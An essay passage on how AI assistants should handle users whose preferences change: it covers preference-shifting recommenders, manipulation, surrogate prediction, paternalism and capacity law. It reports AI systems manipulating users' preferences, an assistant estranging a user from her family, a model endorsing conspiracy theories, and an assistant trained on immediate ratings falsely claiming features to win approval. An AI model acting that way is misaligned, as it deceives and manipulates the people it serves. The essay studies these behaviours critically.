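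They then compare the predicted changes with changes they regard as fairly safe. Their main candidate is "natural preference shifts", which they approximate by simulating what would happen if people saw items picked at random. For each item a person chooses under the new recommender, they subtract its value under the natural preferences from its value under the preferences that recommender produces. The total measures how much the recommender's success depends on having changed people's preferences.

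In the news example, hooking an informed man twice gives a total of 10, because he rates the second month's stories at 12 instead of 2. Informing him gives 0. Subtracting even a quarter of the total from the real-time score would lower hooking from 14 to 11.5, just below informing.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose preferences changed according to a model from earlier research. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse on their measure than a myopic one. The myopic one scored 40% worse than a recommender penalised for shifting preferences. The predictions were almost as good as if the researchers had known the true rules for how preferences changed. That is encouraging, but real people don't follow a known model, and the researchers present the measure as a first attempt.

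The baseline gives the wrong result for the captured man, as it did in the table. Hooking him changes nothing, so it gets a total of 0. If he is informed, he rates the second month's summaries at 6 instead of 1, so informing him gets a total of 5. The measure therefore penalises his recovery. The researchers accept that their list of safe changes is incomplete and that the method will sometimes penalise harmless systems. They suggest treating a large total as a reason to investigate.

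The baseline for a conversation is also hard to define. An assistant that replied at random would be useless, so the nearest comparison for the woman writing to her family is the same six months without the assistant. She might have talked to a friend who took her side just as firmly, or made up with her brother. A randomised trial could show whether an assistant turns users against their families on average, but not what would otherwise have happened to her.

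### Can later endorsement detect manipulation?

Kanwal and Tran would let a system pursue its best estimate of the user's wellbeing, but only within five constraints on how it may change the user:

- Inner coherence: it must not create too much conflict between the user's short-term wants, goals, commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement: judged by the preferences the user has at the end, the user must not be too dissatisfied with how things went.
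- Bounded influence: it must not move the user's preferences too far, or too fast, from where they would have been under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: it must not be expected to increase the factual errors on which the user's preferences depend.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what the user wants, the more it must keep the user's options open.

Of these, reflective endorsement has the most intuitive appeal. People often dislike a good influence, such as a strict teacher, at first and are grateful later. But because this constraint uses the preferences the user has at the end, it has the same weakness as final scoring. The captured man looks back on two months of alarming stories, rates them at 24, and has no complaints. The woman who has cut off her family may be grateful to the assistant for opening her eyes. If manipulation changes how people judge what happened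 to them, their later approval is one of its effects and can't show that it was harmless.

Later rejection is better evidence, because if the woman comes to think that the assistant turned her against her parents, she does so despite its influence. A developer should take regret seriously but not treat its absence as proof that the influence was harmless. For example, the users who still believed the conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed would have passed an endorsement test.

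A developer can learn more from a user's endorsement by changing how it asks for it. It could show the woman the conversations in which her view of her brother changed, along with what the assistant left out, and ask whether she approves of the change after she has spent a few weeks without the assistant. If she approved only because she hadn't noticed the influence, she might well stop approving. But someone whose values have really changed can read every transcript and still approve. Asking before the influence begins avoids that problem, though it would also rule out changes that people only learn to appreciate afterwards, as Diana does.

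The other constraints cover some of what endorsement misses. Epistemic integrity would rule out an assistant that invented insults from her brother, but not one that only ever asked about the true ones. Inner coherence might flag the conflict between her resentment and her lifelong loyalty to her parents, but the conflict would end once she lost that loyalty.

Bounded influence is the most useful in her case because it doesn't depend on what she now thinks. The limit on speed would miss a slow change, but the limit on total change could catch it. Both limits need a baseline, which Kanwal and Tran allow to vary. For a teaching assistant, they suggest a comparison with a human tutor. They admit that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where existing preferences reflect harms such as addiction or discrimination. A designer who wants to free the captured man while protecting the woman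 must still judge which changes are improvements, but the constraints make that judgement explicit, so other people can dispute it.

### When both selves are sound

Some choices change people's preferences without any manipulation. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines a philosopher who can either take a teaching job in Oxford or move to Sweden and become a professional folk fiddler. He will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. A second person is deciding whether to marry, and she will wish she had made the other choice whatever she decides. Neither person is choosing between a healthy self and a manipulated one, so a standard based on health and information gives no reason to favour either of their possible selves.

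More information might settle some of these cases. If the second person wants to marry only on condition that she would still want to be married afterwards, she will lose that wish when she learns that she wouldn't. But many ideals don't depend on our continuing to hold them. Someone who values honesty today doesn't want to be a liar tomorrow, even if by then lying wouldn't bother them. So two well-informed selves with different ideals can still disagree.

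Bykvist shows that two natural principles contradict each other in such cases. The first is that a life is good for you if and only if you would favour it while living it. The second is that one life is better for you than another if you would prefer it whichever of them you were living. Suppose a woman could have either of two lives, and these are her attitudes, with positive numbers for favouring a life, negative for disfavouring it, and zero for indifference:

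| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| While living life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| While living life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She prefers life 1 whichever life she is living, so by the second principle it is better for her. But she would be indifferent to life 1 while living it, and would favour life 2 while living that. By the first principle, life 2 is good for her and life 1 isn't, so life 1 can't be better for her.

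Bykvist gives up the second principle. He compares the numbers on the diagonal, 0 and 6, which show how much she would favour each life while living it, and concludes that Life 2 is better. On this view, the preferences of each possible self count only in judging the life that self would lead.

Carroll and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from a case with the same pattern. A person's original self rates inaction by the system at 5 and influence at 0, while the changed self rates them at 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, yet real-time scoring favours changing the person, because the changed self rates both options higher. Carroll and colleagues count this against real-time scoring and think the system should respect the preference both selves share. Bykvist's rule would favour the changed life, which the changed self rates at 20, over the unchanged life, which the original self rates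 at 5.

Both could be right, since Bykvist asks which life is better for someone and Carroll and colleagues ask what a system should do. But his rule would be a risky target for a system that can change people, because the system could score well just by making them easier to please. In the news example, the rule scores the hooked life at 12 a month and the informed one at 6.

Bykvist avoids that result by assuming that someone has already "laundered" the preferences, removing any that aren't rational, autonomous and authentic. He also assumes that each possible self keeps the same attitudes throughout its life, and leaves conflicts between earlier and later attitudes for other work. His rule can therefore help with the fiddler once a designer is satisfied that both selves are sound. It can't show whether the woman's later self is sound, which is the main question in her case.

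### Instructions from an earlier self

Advance directives raise a version of this problem in medicine. In them, people say how they want doctors to treat them if they later lose the capacity to decide. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, painted much the same picture every day, and turned the pages of mysteries she couldn't follow. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness she got after developing dementia.

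Dworkin thought they should follow it. He argued that people have an interest in pleasant experiences, but also "critical interests" in living by their own view of what makes a life good. Margo can no longer form such a view, so the one she formed when she could should govern. Dworkin favours her earlier preferences because she then had the capacity to shape her life, so in the model's terms his position is closer to privileged than to initial scoring.

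The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that Margo's present interests deserve protection, because she is the one who will live or die. Dresser doubted that people who sign directives know enough about life with dementia, and the dialysis studies give her some support. She also pointed out that many people live day to day without caring much about the overall shape of their lives, and that Margo, unlike a competent person, can't reconsider her directive in light of new information.

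The stakes are lower when a lifelong vegetarian with dementia asks an assistant to order him sausages. If he avoided meat because he disliked the taste, his new taste is what matters. If he thought killing animals was wrong, Dworkin has reason to follow the old conviction, while Dresser has reason to let him enjoy his dinner. His healthy self, considering his actual situation, might agree with either, so unless he left some indication, appealing to a standard state won't resolve the case.

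The manic user is in a better position, because he will probably recover and may have been through this before. He could write a self-binding directive while well, asking others to hold him to it when he is ill. These directives are often called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Dutch law recognises self-binding psychiatric directives. In a UK survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, 82% of the 565 people with bipolar disorder who gave written answers supported them, mostly because they thought illness distorted their thinking. The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical of people with bipolar disorder.

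Suppose the man told his assistant last spring, "If I'm sleeping four hours a night and want to move my savings, remind me of 2023 and ring my sister." That instruction is much better evidence of what he wants when well than a guess based on other people with mania. Unlike Margo, he knows what his episodes are like, described the signs in advance, and can be asked after each recovery whether the instruction still stands.

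Self-binding can also lock people in. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. She may be giving in to temptation, or she may have decided that she was too strict with herself. A man in the first weeks of a religious conversion might tell his assistant to ignore any doubts he has later, and he could regret that instruction for years.

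The manic user's instruction is safer because it applies only during a temporary state. Once he is sleeping normally, he can move his savings wherever he likes. The convert's instruction applies to a change of mind, so the assistant would resist him more firmly the more he thought about his religion and the better his reasons for leaving it. A designer could accept instructions that apply to a temporary condition, and treat those that forbid a conclusion as reminders that the user can cancel after a day or two.

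The woman writing to her family could have arranged little more than a reminder. Before the first conversation with the assistant, she might have written, "If I ever want to stop speaking to my parents, show me this, and tell me to ring my aunt before I decide." The note would give her a reason of her own to stop and think, and the name of someone whose view the assistant hadn't shaped, but it wouldn't prove that her earlier view of her family was right.

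## Estimating what the user would want

Because the manic user left a note about 2023 and his sister, his assistant doesn't have to guess what he wants when he is well. Most users leave no such note, so an assistant has to estimate what they would want in their standard state. It can correct the user's beliefs and ask again, put better beliefs into a model of how the user decides, learn from ratings that users give once they know how things turned out, or predict from the user's record. An assistant should start by correcting the user's beliefs and asking again, because this is the easiest method and usually the safest.

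### Correct the facts and ask again

To use this method, the assistant has to know what the user believes and be right about the facts itself. It can tell the woman who misread the medicine label about her mistake and ask whether she still wants the reminder. Her answer is then her actual preference, so the assistant doesn't have to predict it. She can also correct the assistant if her doctor has prescribed more than the label allows.

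The method fails with people whom a correction can't help. The manic user, for example, may not believe that the failure rate for new businesses applies to his own. The woman writing to her family may have no false belief to correct. A leading question can also produce the answer it suggests, so the wording should be neutral. Most users don't want to answer questions about every small purchase either, which limits how often an assistant can ask.

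### Replace the beliefs in a model of the user

When asking the user won't work, a system could rerun a model of the user's decisions with the system's beliefs in place of the user's, as Yudkowsky suggested for the glass of bleach.

Suppose that, in a model of the manic user, a successful business has a value of 10, losing his savings −20, and leaving the money alone 0. He thinks the business has a 90% chance of success, so the transfer is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 to him, and he asks for it. The system estimates the chance at 20%. With the same values, the transfer is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 20 = −14, so the system concludes that he would keep his savings if he knew the odds.

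A different model explains his request equally well. In it, he knows that the chance is 20%, but the episode has made losing his savings seem trivial, with a value of only −1. The transfer is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so he still asks for it. He has no false belief to replace, so the system would go ahead with the transfer. The system has to separate his beliefs from his values before it can replace the beliefs, and it can't do that from his request alone.

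### Why behaviour is not enough

More observation would not solve this problem, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person by a reward function R (the person's wants) and a planner p, which covers everything that leads from wants to actions, including biases and mistakes. Together these produce a policy π, which is what the person does in every possible situation:

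p(R) = π

An observer sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and so has nothing left to learn by watching. Even then, every possible reward function fits, because for each one some planner turns it into the observed behaviour.

A man who orders tea every afternoon may like tea and be good at getting what he likes. He may want nothing and order tea out of habit. Or he may hate tea and always fail to avoid it. All three explanations fit every order he has placed or will place.

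Choosing the simplest explanation (Occam's razor) can't show whether the man wants tea or wants to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the wants and the planner. The silly explanations are very simple by this measure, since they add almost nothing to a bare description of the behaviour. A realistic account of human biases is probably much longer, although Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and plans to avoid getting it.

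A wrong choice can leave the person much worse off than they could have been. A system's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best it could have done for the person. Whatever the system does, there is a reward function that fits all the evidence and under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree because they share what Armstrong and Mindermann call "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. In their example, a poker player called Alice has a very strong hand. Only one unlikely hand could beat it, but her opponent, Bob, is betting as if he has it. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has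 the better hand. She would call in either case, so her action doesn't show which outcome she wants. If Alice were a computer program, we might find out by reading her code, provided that we understood what its variables stood for, but we can't do that with a human user.

Behaviour can also suggest a preference where there was none. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, considers someone who finds tennis and football equally worth playing, but in such different ways that tossing a coin to choose between them would seem wrong. If she commits to tennis, her record will look the same as if she had always preferred it. An assistant may then treat the matter as settled when she could still decide either way.

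A user's answer to a direct question is behaviour too, so the result still applies when a system asks the user again. Asking relies on the assumption that a calm person who answers a plain question usually means what they say. Few users would object to that assumption, but they might object to others, such as that anyone who takes a large risk has misjudged it. The system will contain some assumptions whether or not anyone chose them, so a designer should write them down where people can dispute them.

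### How often would he have asked anyway?

Suppose the manic user asks his assistant to book a month in Japan, a trip he has mentioned several times over the years. Before the request, the assistant estimates a probability of 0.6 that he would want the trip in his standard state. If he would want it, the probability that he asks for it now is 0.8. If he would not want it, he might still ask because of the episode. Call the probability of that e. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he would want the trip when well, given that he has asked for it, is:

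(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × e)

If e is 0.3, the answer is 0.48 / 0.60, or 0.80. If e is 0.7, it is 0.48 / 0.76, or about 0.63. If e is 0.8, he is equally likely to ask for the trip whether or not he would want it when well, so his request is no evidence and the answer stays at 0.60. If e is above 0.8, his request is slight evidence that he would not want the trip when well.

His request is the same in each case, and only the assumed error rate has changed. A developer who wants an obliging assistant can choose 0.3, one who worries about complaints can choose 0.7, and each can say that the assistant's response follows from the calculation.

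Repeated requests make this worse. If he asks ten times and the assistant treats each request as new evidence, the probability rises to about 0.85 even with e at 0.7. But all ten requests may come from the same episode, in which case the last nine add very little. An assistant that counted them separately would be most confident about the most insistent users, and insistence is common in mania.

### Waiting for the outcome

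When people rate advice straight after getting it, they are partly predicting how it will turn out, and the advice influences their prediction. An assistant can therefore earn a good rating by raising false hopes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the rating after the rater has seen an outcome. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and letting people suffer bad ones may be unethical, so *RLHS* uses a language model to simulate what the user would do and what would happen next. Even if the simulation contains mistakes, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating as long as the simulation doesn't depend on what the assistant told the user.

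The researchers tested the idea mainly on simulated shopping. The assistant could see the products' features, but the customer had to ask about them. A purchase scored −1 if it lacked a feature the customer needed, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest one scored 1. When they trained a small model on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the average score fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome raised both satisfaction and the score.

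Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each use one of two trained assistants and rate it before and after learning whether their purchase met their needs.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Purchase score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
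| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

Before people knew the outcome, they liked the two assistants about equally, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one.

The study made the problem easier than usual. The researchers told participants what they needed, such as 8K resolution, and showed them replies that the assistants had generated in advance. It is easy to check whether a television has 8K resolution, but much harder to simulate how the woman writing to her family will feel in two years, and the simulated woman would have whatever values the model gave her. Hindsight also helps little if the assistant has already won the user over, or if the user is still ill when the outcome arrives.

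Using real outcomes would avoid the simulation, but Anderson and colleagues point out that feedback on them is sparse and noisy. By the time a user's life has gone better or worse, it may be impossible to tell which of several hundred replies made the difference. Training then tends to follow whatever signal is plentiful, usually immediate approval.

### How well relatives predict

An assistant that has worked with a user for years could instead predict what they would want from their past statements and choices. Similarly, when a hospital patient can't decide, doctors in most American states turn to a surrogate, often a close relative, who has to make the decision the patient would have made.

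*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. Researchers asked patients what they would want in imagined situations, such as whether doctors should try to revive them after months in a coma, and separately asked the surrogates to predict the answers. The surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned.

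Discussing the patient's preferences beforehand didn't improve surrogates' accuracy in that review either, and *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, cites similar findings. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which gives a median accuracy of 71%, lists a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

Even 68% may overstate surrogates' skill, because anyone can be right fairly often by predicting what most people want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* describes 200 pairs of patients and surrogates who considered treatments for a stroke. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so someone who had never met them could have guessed yes every time and been right in 97.5% of cases. Kappa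 measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance would produce. Across the four stroke scenarios, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

Shalowitz and colleagues tested a crude rule that ignores the individual patient. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they don't. In the scenarios where the rule could be compared with surrogates, it was right 78.5% of the time and they were right 78.4% of the time. Knowing the patient personally seems to have added very little accuracy, though the scenarios were all hypothetical and probably easier than average.

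A developer should therefore compare any personalised predictor with a rule that just predicts the most common choice. That rule fails users with unusual wishes. Almost no one wants to go wingsuit flying, so the rule would wrongly predict that a user who had asked for help with it didn't want to go.

Some relatives don't try to predict what the patient would want. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's wellbeing than on the patient's preferences. These surrogates may be answering a different question from the one the law requires, though not necessarily a worse one.

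### Predicting preferences with AI

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version of the crude rule, called the Patient Preference Predictor. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that they suggested surveying many people about their characteristics, values, experiences and choices in imagined medical situations. A statistical model would then use the preferences of similar people to predict what a patient would want. Critics object that this threatens the patient's autonomy. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes their view that treatment decisions should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or social status.

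Brian Earp and colleagues, who included Rid and Wendler, responded in 2024 by proposing the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. This would be a language model further trained on the patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, supporters of the P4 compare it to a "digital psychological twin". They accept that some criticisms have merit but think developers should still try to build one.

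Villiger doubts that a P4 would base its predictions on the patient's own values, because it can't infer a preference from personal data without some generalisation. Suppose a woman's messages often mention mountain walks. To predict from them that she would refuse a treatment that left her unable to walk, the system has to assume that people who write such messages tend to refuse it. On Villiger's view, the system has only used her messages to place her in a narrower group.

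This is a fair objection to calling the prediction her own decision, but it isn't a strong reason to ignore the prediction, because her sister would generalise too. The prediction is useful if it is more accurate than her sister's, and a hospital could show it to her sister while leaving the decision to the sister.

Personal data can also be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care were stable, but about 30% changed unpredictably. A model that perfectly captured what patients wrote five years ago would be wrong about many of those who had since changed their minds.

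### Choices people have to live to judge

An AI system has the least evidence for predicting what a user would want when a choice is unlike anything the user has done. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls a choice transformative if you can learn what it is like only by living through it, and it may also change what you value. Her best-known example is having a child. Before you have one, you can't know how much you would value being a parent, so you can't work out whether having a child has a higher expected value than not having one.

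Data from people who have already made the choice may not help an AI system fill the gap because, as Villiger argues, other people's values don't convert easily into the user's. If a parent rates parenthood at 40, that is like hearing that it is 40 degrees outside without knowing whether the figure is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. To convert the rating, the system would need at least two points where the parent's scale and the user's line up, and nobody has found such points. Verbal ratings such as "liked" and "extremely liked" are easier to understand, but people may use the words differently.

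Data about the user doesn't fill the gap either. A system could note how often she watches videos of babies, but would then have to assume that people who watch more of them enjoy parenthood more. It could also let her talk to a simulation of herself as a parent. Villiger points out that the simulation would only imitate someone with children, and he sees no reason to think it would help her more than talking to a real parent who used to be like her. Even perfect predictions wouldn't settle how much weight to give her current values and the ones she would have later.

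Villiger concludes that AI can't make such choices rational if they weren't already. That may be right by his standard, which is that a rational choice has the highest expected value for the person deciding. An assistant can still be useful without meeting that standard. If most people in a user's position who moved abroad were glad they did, she would want to know that, even though she still wouldn't know what living there would be like for her. The assistant should give her the range of other people's experiences rather than a single figure predicting her own.

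People can also try part of some choices. The wingsuit flyer can make a lot of ordinary skydives first, and will learn more about his tastes from them than from any prediction. A couple who look after a niece for a fortnight will learn something about raising a child, though not what it is like to be responsible for one permanently.

### Anchoring on the wrong version

A personalised advisor also has to decide which account of its user to rely on. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, imagines an advisor that models both the user as she is and the person she wants to become, and gives advice meant to bring the two closer together. Suppose she asks whether to eat a meat dish her host has offered. The advisor reminds her that she wants to be a vegetarian, and she replies that this isn't who she is. The advisor may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have changed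 her mind, or she may still hold the ideal and be making excuses because she wants to eat the dish.

Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. An advisor that "drops anchor" holds the user to the values she started with, and could nag her for years about an ideal she has given up. One that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says she values now, so it goes along with every lapse. If she is honest and knows herself well, "I never wanted that" may indicate a mistake in the model, while "I no longer want that" may indicate a change in her.

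For harder cases, Lang proposes that the advisor and the user reason together, with each expected to justify what they say. The advisor would ask for more explanation when a change in values is sudden, large and poorly motivated. It could challenge the user but not veto her decision.

This fits the manic user quite well, since his new indifference to money is sudden and large, although he may be able to give many reasons for it. It works badly for the woman writing to her family. Her change was gradual and she can explain it at length, partly in words the assistant gave her, so it would attract little scrutiny. And if the assistant built its model of her in the fifth month and she later wrote that she missed her brother, it might treat that as the lapse.

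Keeping dated versions of the assistant's model of the user would help a developer see how the model changed and which conversations changed it. A parliament of selves could give each version of the user a vote, but the system would still have to estimate what each one wanted.

### Checking the estimates

An assistant can test its estimate by asking the user for the same decision in different states. It could ask the manic user about Japan tonight, after he has slept, and again in a month, in the same words each time. If he wants the trip every time, the assumed error rate matters much less. If his answer depends on how much he has slept, the assistant has learned something about both the trip and the episode. For the woman writing to her family, the assistant could compare her answer now with her answer after a few weeks away from the assistant. A change of answer doesn't prove that either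 answer was a mistake, because people also change their minds for good reasons.

Developers can also compare predictions with what users choose later, when they are well and informed, which could provide the missing error rate. Suppose many users make requests like the one for Japan during an episode, and the other two probabilities in the example are right. If about 80% of them still want what they asked for after they recover, 0.3 was a good value for e. If only about 63% do, 0.7 was closer. The comparison makes the normative assumption that people judge better once they have recovered, but users can say while well whether they accept it.

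The developer should record each prediction beforehand and keep it from the user, who might otherwise go along with it. The check should also include users whose requests the assistant turned down, to find out how many still wanted what they had asked for. The assistant must not steer people towards what it predicted. Villiger notes that a film service could make its predictions more accurate by recommending one type of film until the viewer comes to like it.

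Some wrong estimates make money for the company that produces them. Anderson and colleagues note that usage-based pricing and retention targets reward continued use even when a user would be better off with less. A companion app, for example, might estimate that its lonely users would, on reflection, want longer conversations. In medicine, the financial incentive can be to provide less care. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients. Most supported the idea of a predictor, but one of their concerns was that it might be used to deny patients expensive care.

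Any one of these estimates could be correct, so a developer has to look for a pattern across many of them. If later choices show that 40 estimates were wrong, and 35 of those mistakes made the company money, the errors are probably not random. The developer can also keep a user's record the same and change which option is profitable. What the user would want doesn't depend on which option makes the company money, so if the estimate changes, something other than the user is influencing it. Someone outside the company should run these tests, since a company has little reason to search hard for mistakes that make it money.

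## When to depart from a stated wish

Suppose the assistant correctly estimates that the manic user would keep his savings if he were well. He still wants to move the money tonight, and it is his money. The estimate alone doesn't give the assistant the right to stop him.

People accept in ordinary life that knowing what would be better for someone doesn't by itself entitle you to impose it. Your dentist might know that you would be better off without sugar, and she can tell you what it does to your teeth, but she has no right to remove it from your kitchen. To do that, she would need another justification, such as your agreement or evidence that you were unable to decide for yourself.

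### The unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of this limit in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought a person's own good is a reason to argue with him, or even beg him, but never to force him. Mill imagines someone about to step onto a bridge that is certain to give way. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back. Mill says this doesn't really infringe the man's liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river.

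If the bridge is dangerous but might hold, Mill thinks the passer-by should warn the man and let him cross, because only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children, for people who are delirious, and for people too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

The woman with the medicine label is like the man in Mill's example who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe, since she doesn't want an overdose. But Mill lets the passer-by seize the man only when there is no time to warn him. An assistant in conversation nearly always has time to warn her, so it can rarely justify doing more on those grounds. The wingsuit flyer has read the warning and still wants to fly. The manic user may fall under Mill's exception for people too excited to reflect properly. Mill's example is least helpful for the woman writing to her family, because the assistant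 has spent six months persuading her to want this, whereas Mill's passer-by had no part in the man's decision to cross.

### Soft and hard paternalism

In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg turned Mill's bridge example into a general rule for the criminal law. Soft paternalists would let the state stop people from harming themselves only if the choice is substantially involuntary, or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Hard paternalists would also protect competent adults from their fully voluntary choices. Feinberg defended the soft version and doubted that it was really paternalism, since it protects people from choices that aren't truly theirs.

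A choice can fail the standard-state test and still be voluntary. A healthy man who skips the gym to watch television may be doing something his rested, well-informed self would advise against, but he is choosing voluntarily, so a soft paternalist would not interfere. An assistant may tell him that he usually feels better after exercise, if he has asked for that sort of reminder, but it may not lock the television.

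Feinberg thought voluntariness comes in degrees, and that we should demand more of it when the possible harm is more serious or harder to undo. The manic user's choice might therefore be voluntary enough for buying a book about start-ups at three in the morning, but not for moving his savings. This is sensible, but a designer could abuse it by raising the standard for dangerous choices until nobody meets it, which would be hard paternalism. Wingsuit flying can kill, so the standard for it is high, and a designer should decide beforehand what would meet it. Having read the accident figures and thought about the sport for months ought to be plenty.

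Feinberg was writing about the power to fine and imprison people. An assistant that won't make a transfer leaves the customer free to use the bank's website, so it needs less justification than a legislature does. This difference shrinks as people rely on assistants for more of their affairs. If the assistant controls the man's accounts and he no longer knows how to use them himself, refusing to make the transfer comes close to forbidding it.

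### The true self as an excuse

Isaiah Berlin would have distrusted an AI system that acted on what users would want if they were healthy and informed. In his 1958 lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty", he warned that rulers who believe in people's "real" selves can ignore what people actually want, and bully or torture them on behalf of those selves. The rulers can even claim that their victims are free, since the victims' real selves have agreed. Berlin called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if they were different with what they actually choose.

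This is uncomfortably close to the idealised accounts, which all appeal to what people would want if they were at least slightly different. But Berlin himself separated two claims. The first is that someone may be coerced for their own good, which he allowed might occasionally benefit them. The second is that if it is for their good, it isn't coercion, because they have really willed it. An account of wellbeing doesn't need the second claim. It can imply that the manic user would be better off keeping his savings without implying that he has agreed to keep them.

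An assistant should observe this distinction when it talks to people. It can tell him, "I think you may regret this once you've slept," but it should never tell him that he doesn't really want the transfer. If it declines, the developer should record that the assistant acted against his wish, so that no one later mistakes the refusal for a service he requested.

A standard state is also much closer to the actual person than the perfectly rational self that worried Berlin. A manic user can complain once he is well, but a government acting for its citizens' perfectly rational selves will never hear from those selves. This reply depends on users having an effective way to complain, however, and it doesn't help someone who never recovers or whom the assistant has persuaded to approve of what it did.

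An assistant that talks to someone every evening may change what she wants without forcing her to do anything, so it is a poor reply to say that an assistant only talks and can't coerce anyone.

### Best interests or will and preferences

Legislators have had to decide when one person may act against another's wishes, and two of their models disagree in ways that matter here.

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires everyone to presume that an adult has decision-making capacity, and anyone who doubts it must show that the person probably lacks it. They must first take all practicable steps to help the person decide, and an unwise decision is not enough to show incapacity. The test assesses abilities similar to the four that Appelbaum and Grisso described, but also requires that the person's inability to decide come from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain.

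If someone lacks capacity for a particular decision, others may make it in the person's best interests. They must consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and so whether the decision can wait. They must also consider the person's past and present wishes, especially anything the person wrote while they had capacity, and the beliefs and values that would have influenced the person's choice. For the manic user, this fairly clearly favours waiting.

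A best-interests decision can still follow the person's present wish. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a 73-year-old man with a long-standing mental illness refused to let surgeons amputate his infected foot, although he would soon die without the operation. The judge found that he lacked capacity, visited him in hospital, and ruled that operating against his will would not be in his best interests.

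Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives disabled people equal legal capacity, meaning the same right as anyone else to make legally effective decisions, with whatever support they need. It also requires safeguards that respect their "rights, will and preferences". In its 2014 interpretation of the article, the committee that monitors the convention rejected capacity tests like the English one as discriminatory, and told governments to support people in making their own decisions instead of deciding for them. The committee also ruled out best interests as a standard for adults, so if nobody can find out what a person wants after serious efforts, others should act on the best interpretation of that person's will and preferences.

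Psychiatrists objected strongly. Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued in 2015 that following the committee would leave some people in severe crises without treatment, and so undermine their rights to health and life, which the convention also protects. The committee's supporters reply that relatives and doctors have long passed off their own preferences as the person's "best interests", and that many people judged incapable had never had proper support. The committee's interpretation is influential but doesn't bind governments. When Canada and Australia ratified the convention, both declared that they understood it to permit substitute decisions in some circumstances.

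The committee's phrase is hard to apply to the manic user, because his will and his preferences may conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has suggested reading "will" as a person's deeper and more settled values, and "preferences" as what they want at the moment. When the two conflict, he would normally give priority to the will. On this reading, the UN model would also protect the savings, for much the same reason as version 6. But this is Szmukler's proposal, and someone who reads the committee literally could object that it in effect brings back the capacity test.

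The models differ more when nobody can discover a person's settled values. English law then allows others to judge what would be good for the person, while the UN model requires them to keep trying to interpret the person's wishes.

An assistant can follow the principles the two models share by presuming that adults can decide, offering help before doubting them, and not treating a strange choice as a symptom. It shouldn't treat its own estimate of a person's capacity as a finding of incapacity. In England, a person can challenge such a finding in court, and the judge may visit them at their bedside.

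### Six responses

An assistant has more choices than obeying and refusing. In rough order of how much they interfere, it can:

- comply, doing what the user asked
- inform, adding a fact the user seems to lack, and then comply if they still want it
- ask a neutral question about what the user is trying to do or whether they have considered a particular consequence
- suggest a delay, which the user can turn down
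- decline to do part or all of the task, openly and with a reason.

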